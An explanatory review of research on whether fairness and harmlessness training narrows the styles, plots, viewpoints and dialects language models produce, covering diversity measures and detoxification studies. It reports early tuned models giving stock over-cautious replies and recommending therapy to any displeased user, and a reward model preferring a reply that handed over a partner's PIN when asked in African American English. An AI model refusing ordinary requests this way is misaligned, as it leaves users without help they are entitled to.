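# Do fairness and helpfulness training narrow what language models can express?

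## What the training steps do and what range means

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models trained in two rounds. In the first, the model learns from a very large body of text. In the second, called post-training, developers use much smaller sets of examples and judgements to teach it to answer requests, refuse dangerous ones and stop repeating stereotypes about social groups.

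The second round, which teaches a model not to insult people, may also lead it to write in fewer styles, reuse the same few plots, voice fewer opinions or include fewer kinds of people in its stories. Expressive range is the variety of styles, topics, viewpoints and portrayals of people that a model produces or can produce on request. Narrowing, also called homogenization, mode collapse or diversity collapse, is a fall in that range after training.

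### From base model to assistant

The first round produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because web pages contain both. Developers usually begin the second round with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. They then use preference tuning, which trains the model on judgements of which of two answers is better.

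The older form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, did it. People chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model (others call it a reward model), a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score. The language model then wrote replies to about 500,000 prompts, the preference model scored them, and training shifted the language model towards high-scoring text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the second network and trains the language model directly on the pairs of replies.

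Either way, the model moves towards what raters tend to like, so some loss of variety would be unsurprising. Bai and colleagues remarked that models tuned by reinforcement learning typically have "much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions", meaning that a few continuations take up most of the probability. They did not tie this observation to one kind of training data.

### Where fairness enters

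A fairness intervention is any step meant to reduce stereotyped, demeaning or unequal treatment of social groups in a model's output. Developers can intervene at almost every stage of the process, starting with the base model's training text, from which they can filter out pages full of slurs.

Debiasing targets specific associations, such as the one between nurses and women. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) mentions one such method, which rewrites gendered wording so that "women in the kitchen" becomes "men in the kitchen". Developers also add safety examples during SFT and preference tuning to show the model what to refuse and how.

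The instructions to raters matter too. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with any text task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into toxic language or into assisting with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the worse one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, so much of what the model learned about offence depended on who was rating.

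Some developers now write their principles down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its general-access models to have, and ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness where they conflict. The document enters training partly through synthetic data. Claude uses the text to construct training examples, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

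The system prompt comes last. It is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. Simon Willison (March 2024) quoted Claude's as stating that the model "doesn't engage in stereotyping". The wording is softer in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers the company's website and phone apps. There, the model is "wary of humor or creative content built on stereotypes, including of majority groups". A system prompt doesn't change the trained model, but it does change the output, so anyone who tests an assistant through its public app is measuring the prompt and the training together.

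### A story about a nurse

A stereotyped association is a link between a social group and a role or trait that a model has learned from text and applies when nothing in the prompt calls for it. The standard example is the link between women and nursing. In the winter of 2023–24, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues had four chat models each write 500 short stories about a nurse (*Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, 2024). The nurse was "she" in 98% of GPT-4's stories and in 100% of those from the other three models. Women make up 88% of nurses in US Census data.

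If a developer succeeds in weakening this link between nurses and women, some of the nurses in the model's stories become men, which makes the stories both fairer and more varied. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a result of this kind. With its correction in place, a Claude model wrote twelve stories about women and twelve about men in 21 of 25 occupations. But the gap between the sexes was only about 2% at the start, so there was little gender imbalance to correct.

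The same aim can also narrow what a model writes. A model may stop giving the character a gender and write "the nurse" throughout, perhaps leaving out the family and home town as well. Finkley and colleagues found something similar in stories about talking animals. Across 23,800 stories from six models, 38.2% of the animals were "it" or another neutral pronoun and 19% had no pronoun at all. Masculine animals appeared in 40.6% of the stories and feminine ones in 2.2%. When 1,327 people completed a nearly identical story, 39.9% made the animal masculine and 13.4% feminine. Compared with the human stories, the models' stories had neutral wording in place of feminine animals, while the share of masculine animals was about the same.

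Avoidance can also hide an association that is still there. The tuned models of Bai and colleagues were less than a tenth as likely as untuned ones to finish a sentence like "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. But when the researchers put the gendered word before the occupation instead, the tuned models' biases closely followed those of the underlying models.

A correction may also overshoot. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) collected stories from ten models. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five.

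Of these studies, only the one on model explanations compared output with and without a fairness intervention. Finkley and colleagues think post-training probably played a part in the animals' missing gender, but they tested finished models and could not rule out differences in the original training text as a cause. The finding about women in 35 occupations has the same limitation. The CEO result comes from a comparison with untuned models, but the tuning covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

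### Four kinds of range

A model can lose variety in one respect and keep it in another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) presents a framework for judging when variation in model output is good or bad, and brings together research on each of the following.

Style and dialect concern how a text sounds. Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety give lower scores to African American English than to standard English. Training a language model to score well on such a reward model would push it away from the dialect, even in inoffensive text.

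Topic is what a text is about, including its plot. If a model writes twenty bedtime stories, the sentences may all differ while the same lost animal finds its way home in the same way. Work that Dhingra reviews found this pattern of varied wording with repeated plot elements, which a count of distinct words would not detect.

Viewpoint covers opinions and values. Several studies in Dhingra's review found that models' default answers to moral and cultural questions are close to the norms of the United States and of English-speaking, Protestant European countries. A user who asks whether grown children should live with their parents could therefore get one culture's answer every time.

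The portrayal of people concerns who appears in a text and in what role. Dhingra distinguishes erasure, where a group hardly appears, from stereotyping, where it appears only in fixed roles. The nurse stories of 2024 show both, since they contain almost no men and cast women in their conventional role.

More variety is not always better. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses should be the same in every answer, while the range of treatments offered should be broad. A model can also show variety in different ways. It can give different answers when several people ask the same question, or give everyone the same answer with four points of view in it. Dhingra notes that current models lean towards the single, balanced answer. Researchers will record that as narrow if they compare answers with one another, but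 as broad if they count the views within each answer.

### What a model does unasked, and what it can do

Default range is the variety a model shows when the prompt specifies no particular style, view or identity. Reachable range is the variety it can produce when the prompt specifies one. Researchers call the reachable range of viewpoints steerability.

The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 deliberately combines a narrow default with a wide reachable range. By default, the model is to be cautious about giving its own opinion on contested political topics. When asked to argue for a position, it is to make the best case that the position's defenders would make, even if it strongly disagrees, and add opposing views at the end. Only very extreme positions are excluded. Swearing is handled in much the same way, since the model is not to swear unless the user asks it to or swears a lot. Testing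 is needed to establish whether the model follows these instructions.

Many experiments fall somewhere between the two. Menz and colleagues also asked for stories with an adjective before the job title, such as a humble nurse or an arrogant surgeon. "Arrogant" brought the share of women among doctors and surgeons below 12% in every model, but no group of adjectives brought the share among nurses below 92%. The nurse result shows a very persistent default, but not that the models were unable to write about a male nurse, because nobody asked for one.

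This distinction affects how serious a loss is. If only the default has narrowed, a user who knows what to ask for can recover the lost range with a sentence, so the loss affects the many people who accept the default. But asking does not help once the reachable range itself has narrowed, and the developer has to fix it.

### The attribution problem

Most studies of narrowing compare a base model with the finished assistant built on it, which has been trained for helpfulness, safety and fairness together, along with mathematics, coding and much else. This comparison can show that something in post-training narrowed the model, but not which part. Dhingra writes that researchers widely attribute homogenized output to post-training driven by safety objectives, but these comparisons can't single out safety training as the cause.

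Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the difficulty because its developers published what it was trained on along with the models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list. The SFT stage has 2.1 million examples, including 302,406 from a collection of real chats, 149,958 mathematics problems from one dataset alone, and 10,957 examples from a safety set called CoCoNot. The DPO stage has about 150,000 pairs of answers, some of them from the same three collections. Any loss of variety found after SFT is therefore an effect of the whole mixture.

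Saved copies of a model from each training stage, known as checkpoints, help narrow down which stage caused a change. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides them, and *Represented but misread* (2026) names OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 as other models that have them. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) used the Olmo 3 checkpoints to follow stories about workers in 15 occupations through SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. When the prompt didn't specify gender, the odds of a female character rose at every stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those of the base model.

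Variety followed a different pattern. For characters the model had made female, variation in content between stories was 0.91 standard deviations above the base model after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.35 at the end. The checkpoints suggest a large gain in variety followed by a loss, which would look like a modest gain if only the first and last models were compared.

Part of the gain from base model to SFT may come from a richer prompt. A base model does not follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story to continue, while they asked the tuned versions to cover the person's skills, background, hopes, daily life and challenges. The pattern also differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that two versions of Olmo 3 went through the same sequence of stages but lost variety at different ones, one at SFT and the other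 at DPO.

To isolate the effect of fairness training, researchers would have to start several models from the same point, change only the fairness data and compare the range of what the models write. Bai and colleagues came close to this in 2022. They trained preference models on mixtures that ran from 100% helpfulness data to 100% harmlessness data in steps of ten points, and kept every mixture at about 42,000 comparisons so that only the proportions changed. They then measured accuracy as how often a preference model gave the higher score to the reply that a human had preferred. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, which shows how directly the two aims can conflict. Larger models were less affected by uneven mixtures. But preference models score text rather than write it, so the experiment could not measure the range of what models write.

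In a follow-up on the same data, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpful part, the harmless part or both. Models trained on both parts were often less accurate than those trained on one. Like the earlier study, this one measured accuracy rather than the range of what a model can express.

The 2022 work contains one observation about range. Early in the project, many of the tuned language models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The model could learn from their data which replies were bad, but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like, so a stock refusal was enough for a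 high score. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

Four years later, in *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues use nearly the same behaviour, a fixed rule of recommending professional help, as an example of how narrow training can affect a model broadly. Safety training plausibly narrowed the early models' output, though the researchers did not measure how much variety was lost. These models are weaker evidence about fairness, because the harmlessness data covered bank robberies as well as insults.

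## How to tell lost range from removed harmful content

When training stops a model from writing insults, its output becomes less varied, as intended. To show narrowing, researchers have to show that variety has also fallen among outputs that meet a stated standard of quality and harmlessness.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model writes 100 bedtime stories, spread evenly over ten plots. Four of the plots rest on stereotypes and six are acceptable. Two developers each tune a copy of the model, and both copies stop writing stereotyped stories. Model A spreads its 100 stories as evenly as possible over the six acceptable plots. Model B writes 90 stories with one acceptable plot and 10 with another.

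The effective number is the number of equally common, distinct outputs that would give the observed variety. Ecologists use it to describe how many species share a habitat. Its usual form is the exponential of Shannon entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of stories with plot i. The base model's ten shares of 0.1 give an effective number of 10, and Model A's six equal shares give 6. Model B's entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.325, which gives an effective number of about 1.4.

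Model A has lost only the stereotyped plots, although its variety is 40% lower than the base model's. The base model's acceptable stories alone have an effective number of 6, the same as Model A's stories. Model B has an effective number of 1.4, so it has lost more than three quarters of the acceptable range.

| | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, all stories | 10 | 6 | 1.4 |
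| Effective number, acceptable stories only | 6 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Chance that two random stories have different plots | 90% | 83% | 18% |
| Share of stories that are acceptable | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the six acceptable plots that appear | 100% | 100% | 33% |

### What the common measures detect

Real stories have no plot labels, so researchers need a way to decide when two texts differ. The oldest measures divide the number of different word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of sequences. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether such counts detect differences in meaning. They asked people to write five replies to a prompt with content as different as possible, and then to pick one reply and reword it five times. The word-sequence count separated the two kinds of set poorly, with correlations between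 0.33 and 0.57 across three tasks, while ratings by other people reached 0.63 to 0.85. Model B could therefore look varied on a word-sequence count by telling one plot in ninety different wordings. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found word-based measures unreliable on low-quality text.

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers often measure variety as the average distance between all pairs of embeddings. In Tevet and Berant's test, embeddings did better than word counts, with the best model scoring 0.59 to 0.77. But when there are many categories, losing some of them barely changes the average distance. If two stories count as 1 apart when their plots differ and 0 apart when they match, the average falls only from 0.90 for the base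 model to 0.83 for Model A, even though Model A has lost four in ten plots.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures of this family in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying how many topics the sets covered, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how different the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Average distance, the most common choice, did so poorly that they advise against using it. The results also depended on the embedding model, and embeddings built to capture style could not detect variety of topic. The test used single sentences, so the measures may rank differently on whole stories.

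A more specialized measure scores contradictions between answers. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, used a model that classifies whether one reply contradicts another, implies it or does neither. A contradiction adds one point to the score, an implication subtracts one, and an unrelated pair adds nothing. On Tevet and Berant's dialogue replies, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with variety of content, level with the best embedding measure and well above the 0.34 for word sequences. The measure suits viewpoints, since "yes, they should live with their parents" contradicts "no, they should move out", but it works badly for plots, because a story about a lost dog doesn't contradict a story about a dragon. On factual questions, a wrong answer would raise the score.

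*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure that extends the effective number to texts without labels. The researcher chooses a function that rates the similarity of any two texts from 0 to 1, then puts the ratings for every pair of the n texts in a table. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to one, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy. If similarity is 1 within a plot and 0 between plots, the nonzero eigenvalues are the plot shares, so the base model scores 10 and Model B scores 1.4, as before. The score also reflects partial similarity, so two equally common plots with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 plots.

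The result still depends on choices that a reader may not notice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of such scores, including the Shannon version, that differ in how much weight they give to rare items. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an effective number of 12.0 for 73 website designs when it uses the similarity between them. When it sorts the designs into six types plus some one-offs, the number is 8.0 with one formula and 6.0 with another. A fall from 12 to 6 between two studies could therefore come entirely from a difference in how they calculated the number.

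None of these measures fully matches what people regard as a real difference. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had 22 people judge whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs differed meaningfully. Vocabulary measures correlated at 0.63 with the majority's judgement, and embeddings at 0.78. Language models acting as judges reached 0.90 to 0.94 when the researchers told them what counts as a difference for each kind of task. Much of that advantage came from simple factual and random-choice questions. On creative writing, which had only 15 pairs, the three judge models ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 and embeddings scored 0.79.

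### Conditions for a sound test

Separating removed harmful content from lost range requires a filter for acceptable outputs, and a biased filter can hide a loss. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects two of the six acceptable plots because their characters speak a minority dialect, a mistake that some toxicity classifiers make. If the tuned model stops producing those two plots, the test will count four acceptable plots both before and after tuning, and so will show no narrowing.

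Measured variety also depends on whether researchers count acceptable outputs per attempt or compare only the acceptable ones. In ten stories, the base model in the example produces an average of 3.9 different acceptable plots, because about four of the ten stories have stereotyped plots. Model A produces 5.0. By this measure, tuning increased the variety a user receives, although the set of acceptable plots stayed the same. This difference in counting may explain why *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports more varied valid output after post-training, yet more repetition in preference-tuned models than in SFT models when it compares only valid programs.

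An effective number describes how evenly outputs are spread but not which ones are missing. A model could replace three of the six acceptable plots with three new ones and still score 6. Researchers can detect this by measuring coverage. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, adapted a pair of measures from image generation. Precision is the share of the model's output that falls within the range of a reference collection. Recall is the share of the reference collection that falls within the range of the model's output. In symbols, with P for the reference distribution, Q for the model's and Supp for the set of texts that a distribution can produce:

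precision = Q(Supp(P)), recall = P(Supp(Q))

To estimate the two ranges, Le Bronnec and colleagues turned 4,000 texts from each side into embeddings and drew a ball around each point, reaching its fourth-nearest neighbour. A text counts as within range if it lands in any of the other side's balls. With the six acceptable plots as the reference, the base model has 60% precision and 100% recall, while Model B has 100% precision and 33% recall.

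A single combined score can obscure this difference. Le Bronnec and colleagues compared a reference set of news about world affairs and sport with two other collections, one with only world news and one that added business and science. The two collections got almost the same score on MAUVE, an established single-score measure, but recall showed that the first missed part of the reference, and precision showed that the second included material outside it.

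Measured against ordinary web text, chat versions of language models had higher precision and lower recall than base models. This is evidence of a trade-off in post-training as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effects of fairness training from those of helpfulness training. Recall would also fall if a model had only stopped producing the offensive parts of web text, because the reference text included them.

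Recall is also incomplete, because it ignores how often each output appears. A model that writes 95 stories with one of six plots and one story with each of the other five has full recall, but its effective number of plots is only 1.3. A sound test therefore reports both coverage and how evenly the outputs are spread.

The models also need the same sampling settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Tevet and Berant found that raising it changes wording more than content. According to *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), a higher temperature often lowers recall. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that sampling settings could make stories from models without alignment training less alike but had little effect on preference-tuned models. Comparing models across a range of settings is therefore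 safer than comparing them at only one.

Changing the sampling settings can have the same apparent effect as fairness training. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) found that, in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, settings that increased diversity also produced more negative text about social groups. A developer could therefore make a tuned model look both fairer and narrower just by choosing more cautious settings for it.

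Differences in quality can also distort diversity scores. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning, told more stories about a girl in a village but produced a wider variety of jokes. It also cut off about a third of its stories early and left the jokes without punchlines. These unfinished jokes would raise a diversity score.

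### Choosing what to compare with

Every claim that a model has lost range assumes some range it ought to have. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a stated context, and that researchers and affected communities should say which differences matter. The base model is the natural reference for finding what training removed, but it is a poor standard for what a model should write. If the base model never wrote about male nurses, a trained model that never does so either would show no loss. Using human writing as the standard avoids this problem, but the standard then reflects the habits of whichever people the researchers recruited.

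For groups of people, researchers must also choose target proportions, such as equal numbers or the shares found in a census. In *Equalized Generative Treatment*, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) proved mathematically that even a model that meets its target may portray one group less fully than another. They then tested models on Wikipedia biographies, about three quarters of which are about men, and discarded surplus outputs until the models' proportions matched. For one Llama model with three billion parameters, precision still differed by 25 percentage points between men and women, and recall by 15. Across their experiments, precision was usually higher for women and recall higher for men, so the models' biographies of women tended to be plausible but to cover less of the variety found in real ones.

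The tests so far measure what the models write by default. To find out whether Model B can still write the four missing acceptable plots, a researcher has to ask for each one. If it writes them well, users who know to ask for these plots haven't lost them.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a less specific probe. It prompted tuned models in three ways: asking directly for a story, having them brainstorm ideas first, and asking for several different stories at once. With all three methods, the tuned models' stories varied substantially less than those of the base models. General requests for variety therefore did not restore the base models' range, though a request for a particular plot might have worked. Jain and colleagues found that the wording of the request matters. Models asked for "different" answers to a mathematics problem did not vary their methods, but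 they found two or three when asked for different solution strategies.

Rios-Sialer tested Claude 3.5 Haiku by supplying the opening of the text instead of giving it an instruction. When the model wrote a love story about a nurse, it made the nurse a woman by default. When the story already began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman anyway. An association that persists despite such an opening is stronger than an ordinary default, but the experiment didn't include an untuned version of Claude, so it can't show whether training created the association. The equivalent test for viewpoints is to ask a model to argue each side of a dispute.

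### When variety is wanted

How much a model's answers should vary depends on the task. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories, from questions with one correct answer to requests for advice. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. Riddles should differ in their creative elements, and gift suggestions should reflect different points of view.

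Ignoring differences between tasks leads to too much variety in some answers and too little in others. In one study, general instructions to be diverse made models give an average of two different answers to questions with one correct answer. When the instructions suited the task, the study's three commercial models kept to one answer on those questions and varied more on the others.

Jain and colleagues also question the common belief that more variety means lower quality. They found a large trade-off in GPT-4o when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, but it nearly disappeared with measures designed for each task. It remained more noticeable in open-weight models. This result calls for some caution because the instructions asked for the same kinds of difference that the judge models then counted. In preliminary training experiments, they also found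 that a model's word choices can become more predictable without a collapse in meaningful variety. The "lower-entropy" outputs that Anthropic's researchers noticed in 2022 therefore do not by themselves establish that plots or opinions narrowed.

Dhingra groups tasks more broadly, by their objective. Factual accuracy and safety favour uniform output, whereas usefulness in open-ended tasks and fair representation favour variety. These categories work well when only one objective applies, as when a model is asked for the capital of France and should always give the same answer.

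These categories help less with real disagreements. In a story about a nurse, both usefulness and representation call for variety, but neither determines whether 12% of nurses should be men, as in the US workforce, or half. In medicine, Dhingra notes, leaving out a patient's age and race can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate, so representation conflicts with accuracy. For a joke about a national stereotype, safety favours refusal and usefulness favours a wide choice of jokes. People who disagree about that joke disagree about whether it does harm, and the categories can't be applied until that question is answered.

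Dhingra acknowledges that the framework "does not prescribe resolutions", but it is useful for making researchers state which objective their test assumes. Where people dispute what is acceptable, researchers can run the same outputs through a strict filter and a permissive one and report both results. If the model's range has narrowed under both filters, the finding does not depend on which side is right.

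### A four-arm experiment

A test can meet all these conditions without showing which part of the training caused a loss. To find out, researchers need to train four copies of the same model: one with neither fairness nor helpfulness data, one with only fairness data, one with only helpfulness data, and one with both.

Suppose the effective number of acceptable plots is 6 with neither kind of data, 6 with fairness data alone and 3 with helpfulness data alone. If the copy trained on both also scores 3, the helpfulness data account for the whole loss. If it scores 1.5, fairness data halve the range, but only in a model also trained on helpfulness data. Comparing only the copy trained on neither with the copy trained on both would show a loss in either case, but not which data caused it.

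All four copies first need the same short round of neutral SFT so that they can answer the same prompts. The fairness data should consist of pairs of answers that differ in how they treat a group and are otherwise equally good. If the fourth copy gets both full data sets, it trains for longer than the others, but if the total amount of training is held fixed, it gets only half of each set. Running both versions would show whether the choice affects the results.

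No published study appears to have run this experiment with fairness data and a measure of range. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) has the closest design. It compares untuned models with versions trained on scores from a safety classifier, a general reward model or both, but it concerns safety rather than fairness, and it measures helpfulness and harmfulness. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measure both diversity and safety in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, but they vary the training algorithm rather than the kind of data.

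On the fairness side, the closest study is by Vérine and colleagues, who fine-tuned models with and without methods meant to treat men and women equally, then measured precision and recall for each group. Training that concentrated on the worse-served group reduced the recall gap for the three-billion-parameter Llama model from 15.1 to 12.9 points. In one of their image models, the same approach cut the gap from 4.2 points to 0.2, but recall for the better-served group fell from 91.7% to 86.6%, so recall for the other group cannot have risen. Fairness training can therefore make two groups more equal by narrowing the range of the better-served one, as measured by recall, at least for images. The experiment did not test helpfulness training separately, so it cannot show how the two kinds of training interact.

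Most other studies compare only a base model with an aligned one, as *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes for studies of creative writing. *Creativity Has Left the Chat: The Price of Debiasing Language Models* (2024) uses this design. Asked to continue a sentence about the computer scientist Grace Hopper, the aligned model gave answers that fell into four tight clusters, while the base model's were scattered. Helpfulness tuning or safety training could have caused this narrowing as easily as debiasing.

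## Detoxified models and minority dialects

The clearest early evidence that a fairness intervention can narrow a model's range comes from 2021. Base models of that period sometimes continued a harmless sentence with slurs or threats. Researchers had developed several methods to prevent this, known as detoxification, and two research teams measured what else these methods removed. Both teams tested models on text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak, and on text that mentions minority groups. Neither team's models had been tuned for helpfulness, so differences between the original and detoxified versions came from the detoxification.

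### Two experiments from 2021

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trained the model further on comments that raters had judged harmless. Another, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier, which scores text for offensiveness, to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote. GeDi combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text. The simplest method generated ten continuations and kept the one with the lowest toxicity score.

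The main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts an existing text. It depends on the probability p that the model gives to each of the text's n tokens (words or parts of words):

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ, perplexity = exp(loss)

A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at every step. A model with very high perplexity on a dialect will seldom write it.

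The harmless test texts were AAE tweets, the same tweets in White-Aligned English (the study's term for the standard English associated with white Americans), and 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification made toxic tweets much less probable, as intended, but it also raised perplexity on the harmless ones. The increase was larger for AAE tweets and tweets that mentioned minorities than for white-aligned tweets. With PPLM, perplexity grew by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Part of the overall increase probably occurred because the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets.

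Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned text. The ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi. The increase is this large partly because perplexity grows exponentially, so a method that pushes a few words close to zero probability can make perplexity very large. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite.

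Human ratings are easier to interpret. Each model received the first half of each of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations of AAE prompts tended to go off topic. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often with AAE prompts as with white-aligned ones.

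In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also filtered a model's original training data. At DeepMind, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained copies on versions of C4 that excluded pages scoring above a chosen threshold on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.

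Even before detoxification, the model trained on ordinary C4 had a higher loss on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, at 5.53 and 4.77 (perplexities of about 252 and 118). Welbl and colleagues think the likely cause is that only 0.07% of C4's documents are in AAE. C4's creators had already removed pages containing words on a block list, which may have contributed to that scarcity. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that this list removes AAE disproportionately. Filtering by toxicity score then raised the loss on both kinds of tweet, but more on AAE.

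Filtering also created new gaps between groups. The original model had almost identical losses on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about actresses. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group in the original model, but its loss increased the most after filtering.

### How a toxicity score penalizes a dialect

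Xu and colleagues trace these losses to the labels that detoxification methods learn from. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with AAE often mistake it for offensive language and label it toxic. Identity words like "gay", by contrast, appear often in comments that raters have correctly labelled toxic, because many toxic comments attack minorities.

A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate dialect spellings and identity words with toxicity. It then gives high toxicity scores to harmless text that contains them, such as a tweet in AAE about talking to one's grandmother on the phone. A language model steered or trained towards low scores can reach them by avoiding insults, but also by avoiding the dialect and the identity words. Under stronger pressure, it avoids both more. Training directly on comments labelled harmless has a similar effect, because the biased labels exclude much harmless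 AAE.

In the output of Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the texts that Perspective API still scored as probably toxic contained the word "gay". Human raters judged that most of the highest-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models were not toxic. Lowering the scores of such models further removes mainly harmless text.

### Why this is lost range

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on tweets that Perspective API had rated harmless. Since toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the offensiveness of AAE, AAE tweets that still get this rating are unlikely to be offensive. Each AAE tweet also had a white-aligned version with the same meaning, so a difference in content cannot explain why perplexity rose more on AAE.

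The range of text that prompts could elicit from the models also shrank. A prompt whose first half is in AAE is a fairly clear request to continue in AAE, but the detoxified models often changed the subject or produced nonsense. Neither study counted how many different things a model could generate in the dialect. Their measurements are closest to recall, since they show how much of people's real writing a model is likely to produce.

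Welbl and colleagues' results are less conclusive on this point. Their AAE tweets scored as toxic more often than the white-aligned ones, so some of the additional loss may reflect the removal of insults. Their filtering did remove harmful language. Loss rose by 0.9 on the web pages most likely to be toxic and by only 0.17 on those least likely. Human ratings of the toxicity of text generated from AAE prompts fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

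A developer could easily have missed the damage. On general prompts, the detoxified models' text was about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before, with differences of no more than 4%. Loss can also understate the effect. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on finished text lets every kind of text through with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most −(ln ε)/n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about actresses. The topic would almost disappear from the output, but the loss on a 100-token text would rise by less than 0.05 per token.

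People can still disagree about which outputs are acceptable. Some Black Americans use reclaimed slurs among themselves without offence, but Welbl and colleagues consider it unsafe for a model to do so because it does not have that identity. This disagreement does not apply to the harmless tweets.

### From toxicity classifiers to reward models

Reward models play much the same role in today's preference tuning as those toxicity classifiers did in detoxification. If reward models systematically give AAE lower scores, preference tuning could suppress the dialect through the same mechanism as in 2021.

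*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and replies from a standard benchmark, before and after translating them into AAE with a set of rules. On the AAE versions, the models were on average four percentage points less accurate at picking the reply the benchmark marks as better. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in standard English, but favoured a reply that gave the PIN when the question was in AAE. All 17 models scored standard English replies higher than their AAE translations. They also tended to favour standard English in reply to AAE prompts, so training on their scores would teach an assistant to answer AAE speakers in standard English. The same pull towards standard prose may affect other writers, including autistic authors who ask a model to rewrite their text.

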